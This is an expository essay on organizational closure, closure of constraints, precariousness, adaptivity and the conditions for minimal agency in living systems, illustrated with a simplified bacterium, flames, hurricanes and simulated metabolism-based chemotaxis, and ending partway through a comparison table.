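The idea that a system can be open and closed at once is older than autopoiesis. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, find it in the work of the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who wrote in 1958 of systems "open to energy but closed to information and control". The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had described organisms as open systems. In 1967, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget replied that an open system also needs some kind of closure to be a system. Materials enter and leave the system, while its parts depend on one another in a cycle. Maturana and Varela's original book on autopoiesis does not explicitly mention closure, but Varela, who had been reading Piaget, made it central to his 1979 book on biological autonomy.

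In Varela's definition, quoted in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, the processes in a closed system must depend recursively on one another to come about, and must make the system a recognizable unit in the space where they occur. Maturana and Varela later called this operational closure. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer give a more exact version in *Laying down a forking path*. At least one of the conditions affecting each process must be a process in the system, and each process must itself be a condition for at least one other. Like Piaget, they insist that a closed system is not isolated. Heat, food and genetic material can pass in and out of it, and its processes may be unable to continue without such exchanges.

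This definition of operational closure can apply to a nervous system as well as to a cell. But a condition can be almost anything that a process needs, so the water cycle also seems to be operationally closed: evaporation is a condition for clouds, clouds for rain, rain for rivers, and rivers for refilling the sea. One could deny that the water cycle is a recognizable unit, but the definition does not include a test for that. Mossio and Bich (2017), who argue that organisms have purposes of their own, make the general point that such purposes require causal circularity but that circularity alone is not sufficient.

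### Rosen's closure to efficient causation

The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had been working on a narrower kind of closure since 1958. He borrowed Aristotle's distinction between a thing's material cause, which is what it is made from, and its efficient cause, which is what makes it. If *f* turns *A* into *B*, written *f*: *A* → *B*, then *A* is the material cause of *B* and *f* is the efficient cause. In a cell, *A* might be a sugar and *f* an enzyme that breaks it down.

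Enzymes wear out, so something has to make new ones. If another catalyst does this, it will need a maker too, which starts an endless regress. An organism has to stop this regress internally, whereas an engineer can bring in a machine from outside. Rosen modelled how an organism could do this with the metabolism–repair system. Metabolism turns materials from the surroundings into products, a repair function uses these products to make the catalysts of metabolism, and the system also produces the repair function. In *Life Itself* (1991), Rosen called a system "closed to efficient causation" if it produces every efficient cause within it, and concluded that all organisms, and no other material systems, are closed in this way.

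Rosen's definition excludes the water cycle. A cloud is the material cause of rain, but the cycle's efficient causes are things like sunlight and the shape of the land, which the cycle mostly does not produce. Montévil and Mossio accept Rosen's basic idea and object mainly that it is too abstract. A biologist looking at a real cell needs to know which of its molecules and structures are the efficient causes. (Rosen also held that no algorithm could fully capture an organism, a separate claim that matters chiefly for machines.)

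### Kauffman's cycle of work and constraints

Stuart Kauffman, another American theoretical biologist, supplied some of the missing physics in the early 2000s. He started from the chemist Peter Atkins's description of work as a "constrained release of energy". Petrol that burns in the open heats the air in all directions, but inside an engine the cylinder lets the hot gas expand only one way, so the gas pushes the piston.

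Making the engine's cylinder also took work, which other machines did in a factory. In a cell, the constrained release of energy does the work of building constraints, which then channel the release of more energy. Kauffman called this a work–constraint cycle. The cycle renews the constraints but not the energy, which enters as food or light and leaves mostly as heat, so the cell continually needs more of it.

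### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio combine Rosen's closure with Kauffman's constraints. Their definitions start from a process that turns *A* into *B*. An entity *C* is a constraint on this process at a time scale τ if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. At time scale τ, the process under the influence of *C* differs from the process without it, as far as *B* is concerned.
2. At the same time scale, the process leaves unchanged all the aspects of *C* that make this difference.

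Blood vessels, for example, are a constraint on the flow of oxygen. Without them, oxygen would diffuse slowly through the body. The vessels bring it close to every cell, and their layout does not change in the time this takes. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. It binds to the reacting molecules and changes during the reaction, but it has returned to its original state by the end. It is a constraint only at the time scale of the reaction, because it changes at shorter time scales and decays at much longer ones.

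A constraint usually acts on a process that could happen without it. A reaction could happen without its enzyme, for example, but it might take centuries. Constraints also don't supply the energy for a process, even in the case of the heart, which seems to give energy to the blood. Montévil and Mossio argue that the chemical energy in the heart's muscle cells is part of the process, because each beat uses some of it up. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which is the same after the beat as before.

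The same molecule can be a constraint on one process and not on another. ATP, which carries energy around the cell, is not a constraint on a reaction that consumes it, because the reaction uses it up. It is a constraint on the longer process that moves energy from the breakdown of sugar to that reaction, because the cell has restored the ATP by the end of that process.

The remaining definitions describe how constraints produce one another:

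- *C*₁ depends on *C*₂ if *C*₁ is a constraint at time scale τ₁ and *C*₂ is a constraint, at time scale τ₂, on a process that produces aspects of *C*₁ relevant to its role as a constraint. Those aspects would not appear without that process.
- *C*₁ depends directly on *C*₂ if, for at least one of those aspects, *C*₂ acts on the last step. In other words, no other process that occurs at τ₂ and helps to maintain the aspect comes after the one that *C*₂ constrains.
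- A set of constraints is closed if every constraint in it depends directly on at least one other in the set, and at least one other in the set depends on it, directly or indirectly. It must also be impossible to split the set into two closed sets. (Without this last requirement, Montévil and Mossio speak of "overall" closure.)

*C*₁ therefore depends on *C*₂ only if *C*₂ channels the production or repair of *C*₁ itself. Supplying *C*₁ with materials or helping it to operate is not enough.

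### A loop of three constraints

Consider a very simplified bacterium. An enzyme in its membrane carries out the last step in making membrane lipids. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, make the enzyme. The membrane keeps in the loose RNA and proteins from which new ribosomes assemble, which would otherwise drift apart. If an arrow means "channels the production or repair of", the dependences are:

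enzyme → membrane → ribosomes → enzyme.

The times below are rough figures for a bacterium such as *E. coli*.

| Constraint | Process it channels | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | Precursors become a lipid in the membrane | 1 second or less |
| Membrane | Loose RNA and proteins become a ribosome | 2 minutes |
| Ribosomes | Amino acids become an enzyme molecule | 20 seconds |

The enzyme, the ribosome and the membrane all meet the conditions for being a constraint. The enzyme can make another lipid once it has released the last, and the ribosome can start another protein once it has finished one. The membrane gains and loses lipids during the two minutes a ribosome takes to assemble, but it remains an unbroken barrier to large molecules, which is its relevant aspect here.

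Ribosomes depend on the membrane in Montévil and Mossio's sense because it keeps in the parts that ribosomes are made of. The membrane also keeps in the amino acids that ribosomes join together, but this only helps the ribosomes to work. If the membrane did nothing else for them, they would not depend on it in this sense, and the set would not be closed.

Montévil and Mossio show that closure always involves at least one constraint that acts more slowly than whatever produces it, and at least one that acts faster. In the example, subtracting the time scale of each constraint's producer from the constraint's own gives 1 − 20 = −19 seconds for the enzyme, 20 − 120 = −100 for the ribosomes and 120 − 1 = 119 for the membrane. The differences add up to zero, as they must in any single loop, because each time scale is added once and subtracted once. None of them can be zero, since a constraint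 must stay the same on the time scale on which it acts but change on the one on which it is produced. So at least one must be positive and at least one negative. Here, the membrane is the constraint that acts more slowly than its producer, and it lasts only if the much faster enzyme keeps working steadily.

Now suppose that an experimenter puts the bacterium in a tiny glass chamber that holds the parts of the ribosomes together just as well as the membrane does. New ribosomes would now assemble with or without the membrane, so the arrow from the membrane to the ribosomes disappears. This leaves a chain:

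ribosomes → enzyme → membrane.

The ribosomes no longer depend on anything else in the set, and nothing in the set depends on the membrane. Removing these two would leave only the enzyme, so closure has failed, even though the contents of the chamber may work exactly as before. They now rely on the glass, a constraint they do not produce, just as the 1974 model of autopoiesis relies on a catalyst it does not produce.

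The original loop is closed even though matter and energy pass through it. Amino acids, lipid precursors and fuel enter, and waste and heat leave. The inputs do not constrain the processes that use them up, so the loop does not need to produce them. Matter can also move from one constraint to another, as when ribosomes build the amino acids of a broken-down enzyme into a new one, but this does not make the new enzyme depend on the old one in the defined sense. The bacterium can also rely on outside constraints, such as the wall of the gut in which it lives. Closure requires only a set of constraints that produce one another, given those surroundings.

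A real cell has many overlapping loops, and many of its constraints depend on the membrane and ribosomes, so removing one dependency will often still leave a closed set. Nobody has a complete list of the constraints in any organism. Montévil and Mossio therefore recommend calling a set a closed system only if it is the largest closed set in the best available description. Otherwise, a biologist who had described only part of a cell and found a loop there would have to call that part a closed system.

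### The water cycle, a flame and a hurricane

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) observe in *A Matter of Time* that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave in a stable or recurrent way, so they consider returning to an attractor too permissive a test of agency. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) claim that closure of constraints distinguishes biological systems from other natural systems. Whether it does depends on how the definition of closure applies to cases like flames, hurricanes and thermostats.

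Montévil and Mossio exclude the water cycle because clouds, rain, rivers and seas turn into one another. A cloud that falls as rain is used up, like the sugar that an enzyme breaks down. The sun and the ground channel the process, but the cycle does not produce them. The exclusion follows from the condition that a constraint must survive the process it acts on, so it would apply to any cycle that consists only of things turning into other things.

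The water cycle includes some constraints, such as riverbeds. A riverbed directs the water and hardly changes in the time the water takes to reach the sea, but over centuries the flow cuts the bed. A bed that helps to maintain only itself is not closed, because each constraint in a closed set has to depend on another one. However, a geographer could divide the river into an upper and a lower stretch. The upper stretch channels the water that shapes the lower one. If the lower stretch also affects how the upper one erodes, as when a waterfall wears its way upstream, the two arguably form a closed set.

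The candle flame is a more familiar candidate. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* sets out the philosopher Mark Bickhard's account of how a flame helps to sustain itself. The flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporizes wax, and sets up a convection current that brings in oxygen. One could count the hot zone and the current as two constraints. The heat drives the current, which keeps the hot zone going by supplying it with oxygen.

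The hot zone fails the test, though, because it loses heat to the wax it vaporizes. It stays hot only because burning replaces that heat, and Montévil and Mossio specify that replacing such a loss through another process is not enough. A membrane also loses and gains lipids, but it does not use them up in assembling ribosomes. The wick is a better example of a constraint, at least over short periods, but the flame does not produce it.

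Even if the relevant constraint is the flame's shape and not its heat, there seems to be good enough reason to exclude the flame, because its shape exists only in the burning gas and disappears as soon as the burning stops. Someone could defend the shape as a constraint by pointing out that Montévil and Mossio separate the architecture of the heart from the energy it channels, but the heart's muscle fibres are still there between beats.

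A hurricane is harder to exclude in this way, since its circulation can last for many days while the air in it keeps changing. Low pressure at the centre draws in moist air, which spins faster as it approaches. The strong winds increase evaporation from the warm sea, and the vapour releases heat when it condenses, which keeps the pressure low. We could count the low pressure and the ring of winds as two constraints that sustain each other. Theorists of biological autonomy usually count the whole circulation as a single constraint, which cannot be closed, so the hurricane is excluded only because of how they count constraints.

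One reasonable rule would be to count two constraints only if one can be changed without changing the other, at least for a while. An enzyme taken out of a cell, for example, can still work in a test tube. A hurricane's winds and low pressure cannot be separated like this, because a change in one soon alters the other, so the rule gives a principled reason to treat the hurricane as one constraint. It does not help with the river, since an engineer can dredge the lower stretch without immediately changing the upper one.

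Some philosophers object that closure of constraints covers many simple systems that nobody considers alive, and the river example seems to support them. The objection is much weaker against Montévil and Mossio's definition than it would be against a definition of life, because they deliberately leave open whether closure is necessary and sufficient for a system to be biological, and whether some nonliving systems have it. But anyone who uses closure as the only test of agency would have to explain why a river is not an agent.

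### Precariousness

Di Paolo and colleagues require an autonomous system to be precarious as well as operationally closed. They call a network precarious if its processes would tend to run down without the relations that enable them. For example, most of the processes in a cell soon stop if the rest of the cell is gone, whereas a computer's components stay intact when someone takes it apart.

This addition does not obviously exclude the water cycle, since rivers would run dry if it stopped raining. Precariousness also differs from closure of constraints. A flame is extremely precarious, but it is not closed by Montévil and Mossio's definition. Conversely, steel machine tools that make all of one another's parts could form a closed set, yet if they all stopped, most would still be in good condition years later. Montévil and Mossio say that constraints typically degrade over long time scales,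 but they do not specify how quickly. Precariousness also seems to come in degrees, whereas closure does not.

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, divide precariousness into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. Roughly, these mean that the whole system can fall apart, that its individual processes can stop, and that it can lose the flow of energy that keeps it away from equilibrium. They illustrate all three with the glider, a small travelling pattern in the Game of Life. In their analysis, each type of fragility depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition and which are emergent, because only emergent aspects can disintegrate if nothing maintains them.

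For Beer and colleagues, systemic precariousness requires that a system's identity emerge from some substrate into which it can decay. A glider in the Game of Life meets this requirement because it is emergent and a collision can turn it into scattered squares. The grid and the rule are hardwired, so nothing that happens on the grid can damage them. The 1974 model of autopoiesis also meets the requirement, because its closed chain can break up into links and substrate particles. But only part of the model is fragile, since its catalyst is hardwired and never decays.

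Beer and colleagues also distinguish limits that arise from a system's own organization from limits that a modeller imposes. Most researchers who simulate living systems impose limits. They might declare a simulated cell dead when some essential chemical falls below a chosen level, even though the program could go on calculating what happens next. No one has to choose the glider's limit, because after a fatal collision the glider no longer exists, even though the squares and the rule remain.

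Every cell can run out of energy, but a glider in the ordinary Game of Life cannot, because applying the rule uses up nothing on the grid. A cell's individual reactions can also stop, and it can lose its overall organization. Almost everything a cell depends on, apart from its atoms and the laws of physics, needs upkeep.

### Where the definitions still differ

Rubin and colleagues list other kinds of closure, including semantic, catalytic and metabolic closure, and object that researchers often confuse closure with mere feedback or self-organization. Their proposal is close to Rosen's. They think organizational closure is best understood as a circle of efficient causes through which living things keep producing the conditions of their own existence.

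López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise treat closure to efficient causation, organizational closure and semantic closure as closely related descriptions of a single property. A system has semantic closure, an idea from the American physicist Howard Pattee, if its symbols help to construct the mechanisms that interpret them. DNA, for example, specifies the proteins that the cell uses to read DNA. These definitions are not equivalent, although all these kinds of closure may well occur together in real organisms. The loop of enzyme, membrane and ribosomes is a closed set of constraints, but it contains no symbols. Adding the DNA that specifies the proteins, together with the machinery for reading and copying it, could make the system semantically closed as well.

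The theorists also disagree about whether closure is enough to make something an organism. For Rosen, any material system with closure to efficient causation is one. Montévil and Mossio say that something can be closed without being an organism. A chemist who built the three-constraint loop in a laboratory would have made a living thing if Rosen's definition applied to it, but not necessarily according to Montévil and Mossio.

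Theorists also differ in how they treat time. Rosen's diagrams show what produces what, but not when. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that closure has to unfold over time, because constraints act, decay and are renewed at different rates. Montévil and Mossio use time scales to define constraints and the dependences between them, but they think the whole network has to be described as one "block" covering all the relevant time scales, since its parts rarely all operate at once. A snapshot of the simplified bacterium would therefore not show that it was closed.

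It is also unclear where a closed system ends. Di Paolo and colleagues point out that operational closure does not make the membrane the edge of a cell's organization, because the processes that maintain the membrane belong to the network like any others. For closure of constraints, the difficulty is that organisms often depend on one another. If some people in a group hunt and others cook, they may all need each other to survive. Montévil and Mossio do not want to call the group a single closed system, and their requirement that dependence be direct is one way to avoid this. The food that hunters bring in goes through several more steps before it maintains anyone's body, so the others presumably depend on hunting only indirectly. The requirement therefore excludes the group, but Montévil and Mossio acknowledge that they give no theoretical justification for it.

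López-Díaz and Gershenson require more than closure for agency. They call a system autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints while remaining open to matter. To be an agent, it must also regulate its interactions with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. By this standard, the simplified bacterium could be autonomous but not an agent. If it ran short of amino acids, its ribosomes would slow down and its enzymes would go unreplaced, but nothing in the loop would make it look for more amino acids.

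## From self-maintenance to action

In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis alone cannot explain why living things act. The definition of autopoiesis only separates the living from the dead, so it applies equally to a bacterium surrounded by food and to one about to starve. It therefore cannot account for illness, exhaustion, or any other change that makes an organism's situation worse without killing it. But acting to improve a situation only makes sense if some situations are better than others.

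An autopoietic system can be robust without acting. A glider in the Game of Life survives in some surroundings and not in others, but it travels the same way whether or not it is about to hit something. According to *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez, 2008), Di Paolo also noticed that an autopoietic network would still be autopoietic if its processes ran backwards in time. Actions can't be reversed this way, because a response has to come after what prompted it.

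Di Paolo's remedy was to require adaptivity as well. Every self-maintaining system has a viability boundary, the limit beyond which it can no longer keep itself going. When its state is close enough to this boundary, an adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, distinguish tendencies that lead toward the boundary from those that lead away. It then turns the first kind into the second, or at least brings them closer to the second, so that its state does not reach the boundary while still heading outward.

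Suppose a bacterium dies when its energy store reaches zero. One bacterium has 30 units left and is losing 2 per minute, so it will die in 15 minutes. Another has only 20 units but is gaining 1 per minute. The second is closer to the boundary, yet only the first needs to change its behavior. A bacterium that responded only to the size of its store would get this wrong, so adaptivity requires some sensitivity to the direction of change.

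The first bacterium could save itself by slowing its metabolism or by swimming toward more sugar. Both responses would be adaptive, but only swimming would change how the bacterium interacts with its surroundings, so only swimming could count as an action. Di Paolo describes four phases in such an action: the system senses a harmful tendency, a response starts, the tendency reverses, and the response ends.

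### Reacting and acting

A candle flame recovers from a small puff of air. Its temperature rises again, and the hot air resumes flowing upward. Moreno and colleagues grant that the flame compensates for the disturbance, but they argue that it merely reacts and does not act. They cite Howard Pattee's view that active compensation requires selecting between alternatives. A tree that springs back after the wind has bent it does not select anything, because the laws of physics determine what it does next.

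"Selection" seems to mean that the system contains a part that could be in more than one state, and that this part's state determines which way a process goes. It cannot mean an exemption from the laws of physics, which also govern bacteria. The motors that drive *E. coli*, for instance, can turn in either direction. One direction makes the bacterium run, and the other makes it tumble. Something else in the cell determines which way the motors turn, and nothing in the tree or the flame plays a comparable role.

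Moreno and colleagues therefore distinguish constitutive processes, which produce the system, from interactive processes, which control its exchanges with the surroundings. Their example of an interactive process is a cell pumping ions out through its membrane. Without the pumps, water would flow in until the cell burst. The pumps run on energy from the cell's metabolism, which in turn depends on the pumps, so controlling the exchange is part of how the cell maintains itself.

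Having large effects on the surroundings is not enough for agency either. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, points out that a tornado sustains its own pattern and is clearly a source of change, but does not want to call it a full agent. Such storms are usually short-lived, have little capacity to adapt, and leave nothing behind that could reproduce them.

### Three conditions

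In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed a more systematic test. They complained that the usual definitions of an agent use terms that need defining just as much. A standard artificial intelligence textbook, for example, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, but this doesn't explain what acting is.

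Their own starting point is that agency involves at least "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in a particular environment. They derive three conditions from this phrase. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), it must be a source of the activity (interactional asymmetry), and the activity must be subject to a norm (normativity).

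The individuality condition excludes things whose boundaries depend on an observer. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because we find it convenient to group them. A clock's parts are physically connected, but which of them belong to it as a clock still depends on people who want to tell the time. Barandiaran and colleagues think that most robots are individuals only in these observer-dependent ways. They argue that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end.

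The argument shows that some agents must draw their own boundaries, but not that all must. A person could draw a robot's boundary, and the regress would stop with the person, whose boundary nobody else has to draw. Barandiaran and colleagues can still say, following the philosopher Hans Jonas, that the robot's identity comes from people, but then they need a separate reason to think that an agent's identity cannot come from others.

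### The gliding bird and the diver

It is harder to say what makes a system the source of its activity. Whether the system supplies the energy seems to distinguish a cell that pumps ions from one that bursts because water flows in, but this test fails in other cases. An agent need not supply most of the energy for its action. A gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings, yet gliding toward a target is surely something the bird does. Supplying the energy isn't sufficient either, because a person with Parkinson's disease supplies the energy for a tremor, which isn't something the person does.

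Another idea is to treat the system as the source of an interaction if changes inside it reliably come before changes in the interaction and help to predict them. Barandiaran and colleagues object that the available measures of this statistical influence usually assume that the data's statistics stay constant over time and that relationships are close to linear. They also compare someone who dives off a cliff with someone who falls off it. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, and the physical difference between them lasts only a split second at the edge. The measures would probably miss this difference without data on a large number of nearly identical dives and falls.

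This example shows only that statistical measures are impractical, not that they measure the wrong thing. The split second at the edge does contain a difference in what causes what. Barandiaran and colleagues seem to accept something like this, since they suggest investigating how measures of energy and correlation relate to their proposal.

Their proposal is that an agent modulates its interaction with its surroundings. They write it as three equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

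d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), during an interval *T*, where *p* is part of *Q*

*S* is the state of the system and *E* is the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each changes in a way that depends on both. *Q* stands for the conditions under which they interact, such as the shape of a wing or the firmness of the ground, and *p* for the conditions that the system can alter. In the third equation, the system's state sometimes changes *p*. The asymmetry is that there is no matching equation in which the environment changes *p*.

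Before the dive, *Q* includes solid ground under the diver's feet. The diver's muscle movements change *S*, which changes *p*, and the diver goes into free fall. An accidental fall obeys the same equations, but something other than the person's own modulation, such as a gust of wind, changes *p*. The effect also depends on the rest of *Q*. In the middle of a field, the same muscle movements would produce only a hop.

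For example, a cell might sit in a drop of water of the same volume, with a sugar concentration of 2 inside the cell and 10 outside. Sugar crosses the membrane at a rate of *p*(*E* − *S*), where *p* is the membrane's permeability. If *p* never changes, sugar flows in until the concentration is 6 on both sides. If the cell instead closes its channels when its own concentration reaches 5, *p* falls to zero and the flow stops with 5 inside and 7 outside. The cell modulates the interaction only in the second case, although the law of diffusion is the same in both and the cell uses no energy to move the sugar in either.

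Someone could object that *p* is just another variable. If we give permeability its own equation, we get three variables that affect one another, and the third equation loses its special status. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that this may not be possible for some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the edge of the cliff. But it is possible for permeability, and they concede that the choice between a parameter and a variable is often up to the modeller. Interactional asymmetry therefore depends partly on how we describe the system, which was also a problem for the convergence criterion.

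The condition is also fairly easy to meet. An agent must modulate its interaction "systematically and repeatedly", which a geyser arguably does by erupting whenever its hot water builds up enough pressure. The robot that carries a vase does so whenever it opens or closes its hand. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that none of their conditions is sufficient without the other two.

### Norms and the five cases

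The remaining condition is that the system must regulate its interaction according to a norm, a standard by which what it does can succeed or fail. A planet has no such standard, since it cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The norm must also be the system's own, not just one that an observer applies to it. Barandiaran and colleagues trace a living thing's norms to what it needs to keep existing, though whether these needs give it genuine norms is a further question.

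They apply the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does it generate the norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
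| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas fails on every count because a container it did not make sets its boundaries. The cell and the kitten show that an interaction can serve a system's needs without being something the system does. Osmosis may balance the cell's concentrations, but nothing in the cell controls it. The kitten has to stay warm to survive, but its mother is the one who moves it closer. A patient on an operating table is in the same position as the kitten. The tremor is the reverse case, because the movement comes from the person but does not respond to any norm.

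These verdicts apply to particular interactions, not to the whole animal. A kitten that crawls to its mother because it is cold would presumably pass, and so would the person with the tremor when reaching for a glass of water. This is sensible, since even clear agents spend much of their time undergoing things rather than doing them.

The bacterium's row covers only chemotaxis (movement toward or away from chemicals) that depends on the bacterium's metabolism. According to the best-known account of *E. coli*, the most familiar swimming bacterium, its steering does not depend on its metabolism, so it is unclear whether *E. coli* would qualify.

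### A definition that does not require life

Barandiaran and colleagues want a definition that describes what kind of organization would satisfy the conditions, and does not just restate them. By their definition, a system *S* is an agent for a particular coupling (interaction) *C* with an environment *E* if and only if:

1. *S* is an open autonomous system, meaning a network of processes that is both operationally closed and precarious. The environment consists of the processes outside *S* that can affect it and that it affects. *S* also depends on certain conditions, which its own organization specifies and which depend in turn on *E*.
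2. *S* modulates *C* adaptively. It alters the constraints that determine the interaction, and the alteration contributes to maintaining some of the processes that make up *S*.

The first part is supposed to provide the individual and its norms, and the second provides the asymmetry. Together they describe a circle in which the system's organization makes its actions possible and its actions help maintain the organization.

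The definition doesn't mention metabolism or cells, so the processes could be patterns of brain activity, habits or social practices as well as chemical reactions. A habit might qualify if acting on it strengthens it and it would fade without use. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that life is not necessary for agency but is sufficient, at least where an organism has to regulate its interactions. Other theorists of biological autonomy, including some whose work they build on, confine agency to living things. The broader definition does not rule out machines, or programs such as language models, in advance. But Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only optimizes a function someone else has fixed is not a model of agency. That would exclude the square-root program and probably the vase-moving robot, however robust they are.

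Because the alteration has to maintain only some of the system's processes, the same behaviour can count as adaptive at one level and harmful at another. Lighting a cigarette helps to maintain the habit of smoking but damages the smoker's lungs. Barandiaran and colleagues expect most natural agents to involve several levels of autonomy, so they could accept this result. But it means we can't say whether a behaviour is adaptive until we specify the network.

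A more serious difficulty is that the definition, read literally, covers only successful actions. A bacterium that swims toward a poison changes its interaction with its environment in a way that does not contribute to its maintenance, so it would not be acting. But the normativity condition requires that agents be able to fail. The obvious fix is to require only that the mechanism behind the action contribute to maintenance in most cases, or in the circumstances where it normally operates. Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity already has a similar qualification, since it requires successful regulation only "in some circumstances".

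### Regulation as a second layer

Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, give a different account of what must be added to self-maintenance. They start from the core regime in which an organism produces and maintains its components, which corresponds to the closed set of constraints. They then add regulation, a second-order control that acts on this regime in response to particular changes inside or outside the organism.

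They contrast regulation with dynamic stability, in which a whole network absorbs a disturbance without any part controlling the others. If a chemical builds up in a cell, for example, the reactions that consume it may speed up simply because there is more of it. Regulation requires a subsystem distinct from the one it controls. One of their examples is the lac operon, a group of genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar lactose. When there is no lactose, a protein called a repressor binds to the DNA and blocks these genes. When lactose arrives, a molecule that the cell makes from it releases the repressor from the DNA, and the cell can start making the enzymes that digest lactose. These enzymes are ordinary constraints on digestion. The repressor determines whether the cell makes them and takes no part in digestion itself.

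The simplified bacterium made of three constraints has only the first layer, and its slowdown when amino acids run short is at best dynamic stability. We could add a protein that detects the shortage and makes the bacterium swim. The ribosomes would have to produce this protein, so it would belong to the system it helps to maintain. But it would act on that system's exchanges with its surroundings, not on any one step of production.

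This lets us distinguish agency from maintenance. A part of an organism is involved in agency if the organism's closed organization maintains it and it helps maintain that organization by governing an exchange with the surroundings. A pump that expels ions at a constant rate would be enough for minimal agency. In adaptive agency, the organism also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings when conditions change, as it would if a second mechanism adapted the pump to the saltiness of the water. Theorists of autonomy disagree about whether the minimal form counts as agency. Di Paolo argued that a system needs more than the ability to persist in a stable environment, so the adaptive form seems closer to what the argument requires. The lac operon is an example of regulation with little agency, because it mainly changes what the cell does with sugar it has already absorbed.

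Barandiaran and colleagues are wary of subsystems that control the rest of the agent, and say that the agent as a whole must modulate its interactions. In their view, a controller that follows a fixed rule regardless of the agent's current state is an external constraint on the agent, even if it is inside the agent's body. They admit that they are unsure how to classify reflexes, which often help an animal survive but work independently of most of the animal. Bich and colleagues, by contrast, only call a process regulation if it has a distinguishable controller. The two views are compatible if the controller is distinct but remains sensitive to the organism's condition. How much sensitivity a bacterium's steering needs is partly a practical question, and several computer models are relevant to it.

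### Bacteria that steer by their metabolism

In 1969, the American biologist Julius Adler published experiments that seemed to show that *E. coli* steers without regard to its metabolism. The bacteria swam toward some chemicals they could not digest, but not toward others they digested readily. Some mutants could still digest certain chemicals but no longer swam toward them. Adler concluded that the bacteria respond to a chemical's effect on their surface receptors, regardless of what it does for them once inside.

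But in later experiments, blocking the metabolism of an attractant stopped the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* from swimming toward that attractant but not others. Even *E. coli* turned out to swim toward glycerol, one of the digestible chemicals that had not attracted it in Adler's experiments. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, asked how much steering a metabolism could produce without receptors.

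Each of their simulated bacteria contains a catalyst that uses material and energy from outside to make more of itself, and that decays if supplies run out. The bacterium either runs in a straight line or tumbles to a random new direction, and its chance of tumbling is proportional to the concentration of the catalyst. A well-fed bacterium therefore tumbles so often that it stays where it is, while a hungry one moves away. Unlike the *E. coli* described at the beginning, which tumbles less when conditions are improving, these bacteria tumble more when conditions are good. Egbert and colleagues call this strategy selective stopping.

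They spread 100 of these bacteria evenly over a square and ran six experiments:

- With a single source of food, the bacteria gathered around it.
- When a second kind of food was available everywhere, they mostly stayed where they were and no longer gathered at the source.
- With different foods in two corners, they gathered in both. Halfway through, the experimenters added a chemical that made one food indigestible. The bacteria left that corner but were still drawn to the other.
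- When food was everywhere and the experimenters added a poison that blocked its metabolism, the bacteria moved away from the poison.
- Some bacteria had to pick up an ingredient on the left of the square before they could digest the food on the right. The food attracted only those that had done so.
- With two foods and a poison distributed in different patterns, the bacteria collected where the combination allowed their metabolism to run well, and not where either food was most concentrated.

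The second, third and fourth results match observations of real bacteria. The fifth and sixth go beyond those observations and seem the most relevant to agency. Whether a chemical attracts a simulated bacterium depends on what the chemical would do for it at that moment. The simulated bacteria can also avoid a poison that neither they nor their ancestors have ever met, because they respond to its effect on their metabolism. In the later paper *Behavioral metabolution*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo described this as an evaluation of new situations that is intrinsic to the bacterium.

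The model supports less than this description suggests. The chemical reactions make only the catalyst, and the program supplies the membrane and the machinery for swimming. Food never runs out, and movement uses no energy. Egbert and colleagues also report that the steering does not strictly require a catalyst that makes more of itself, and that a much simpler reaction would have produced most of the same behaviour. Robots that turned at random when their fuel tanks were full and drove straight when fuel was low might well gather at filling stations in the same way. The model shows that a system can steer by its own condition with very little machinery, but not that it must produce itself to do so.

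### Is it better to steer by metabolism?

*Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Egbert, 2013) uses an even simpler model to compare steering by metabolism with steering that ignores it. The model tracks only the amount of food around a bacterium and the amount of metabolites, the products of its metabolism. The bacterium dies if its metabolites fall to zero and bursts if they rise above a certain limit. The lower limit follows from the chemistry of the model, but Egbert added the upper one because otherwise the best strategy would be to eat as much as possible.

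The model has two kinds of living state. In a viable state, the bacterium will survive even if the amount of food stays as it is. In a precarious state, it will die unless the amount of food changes. ("Precarious" has a narrower meaning here than in the definition of autonomy, which requires every process in the network to be at risk of running down.) The bacterium can increase or decrease its food at a limited speed, for instance by swimming, and Egbert tested four rules for doing so:

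| Rule | What the bacterium does | How it can go wrong | Rank by starting conditions survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food level | Moves toward a fixed concentration of food (1.12) | Leaves rich food when its metabolism needs it | 3rd |
| Metabolite level | Seeks food when metabolites are below a target (4.0), avoids it when they are above | Turns away from food too late and bursts | 4th |
| Rate of change | Seeks food when metabolites are falling, avoids it when they are rising | Settles in states close to death | 2nd |
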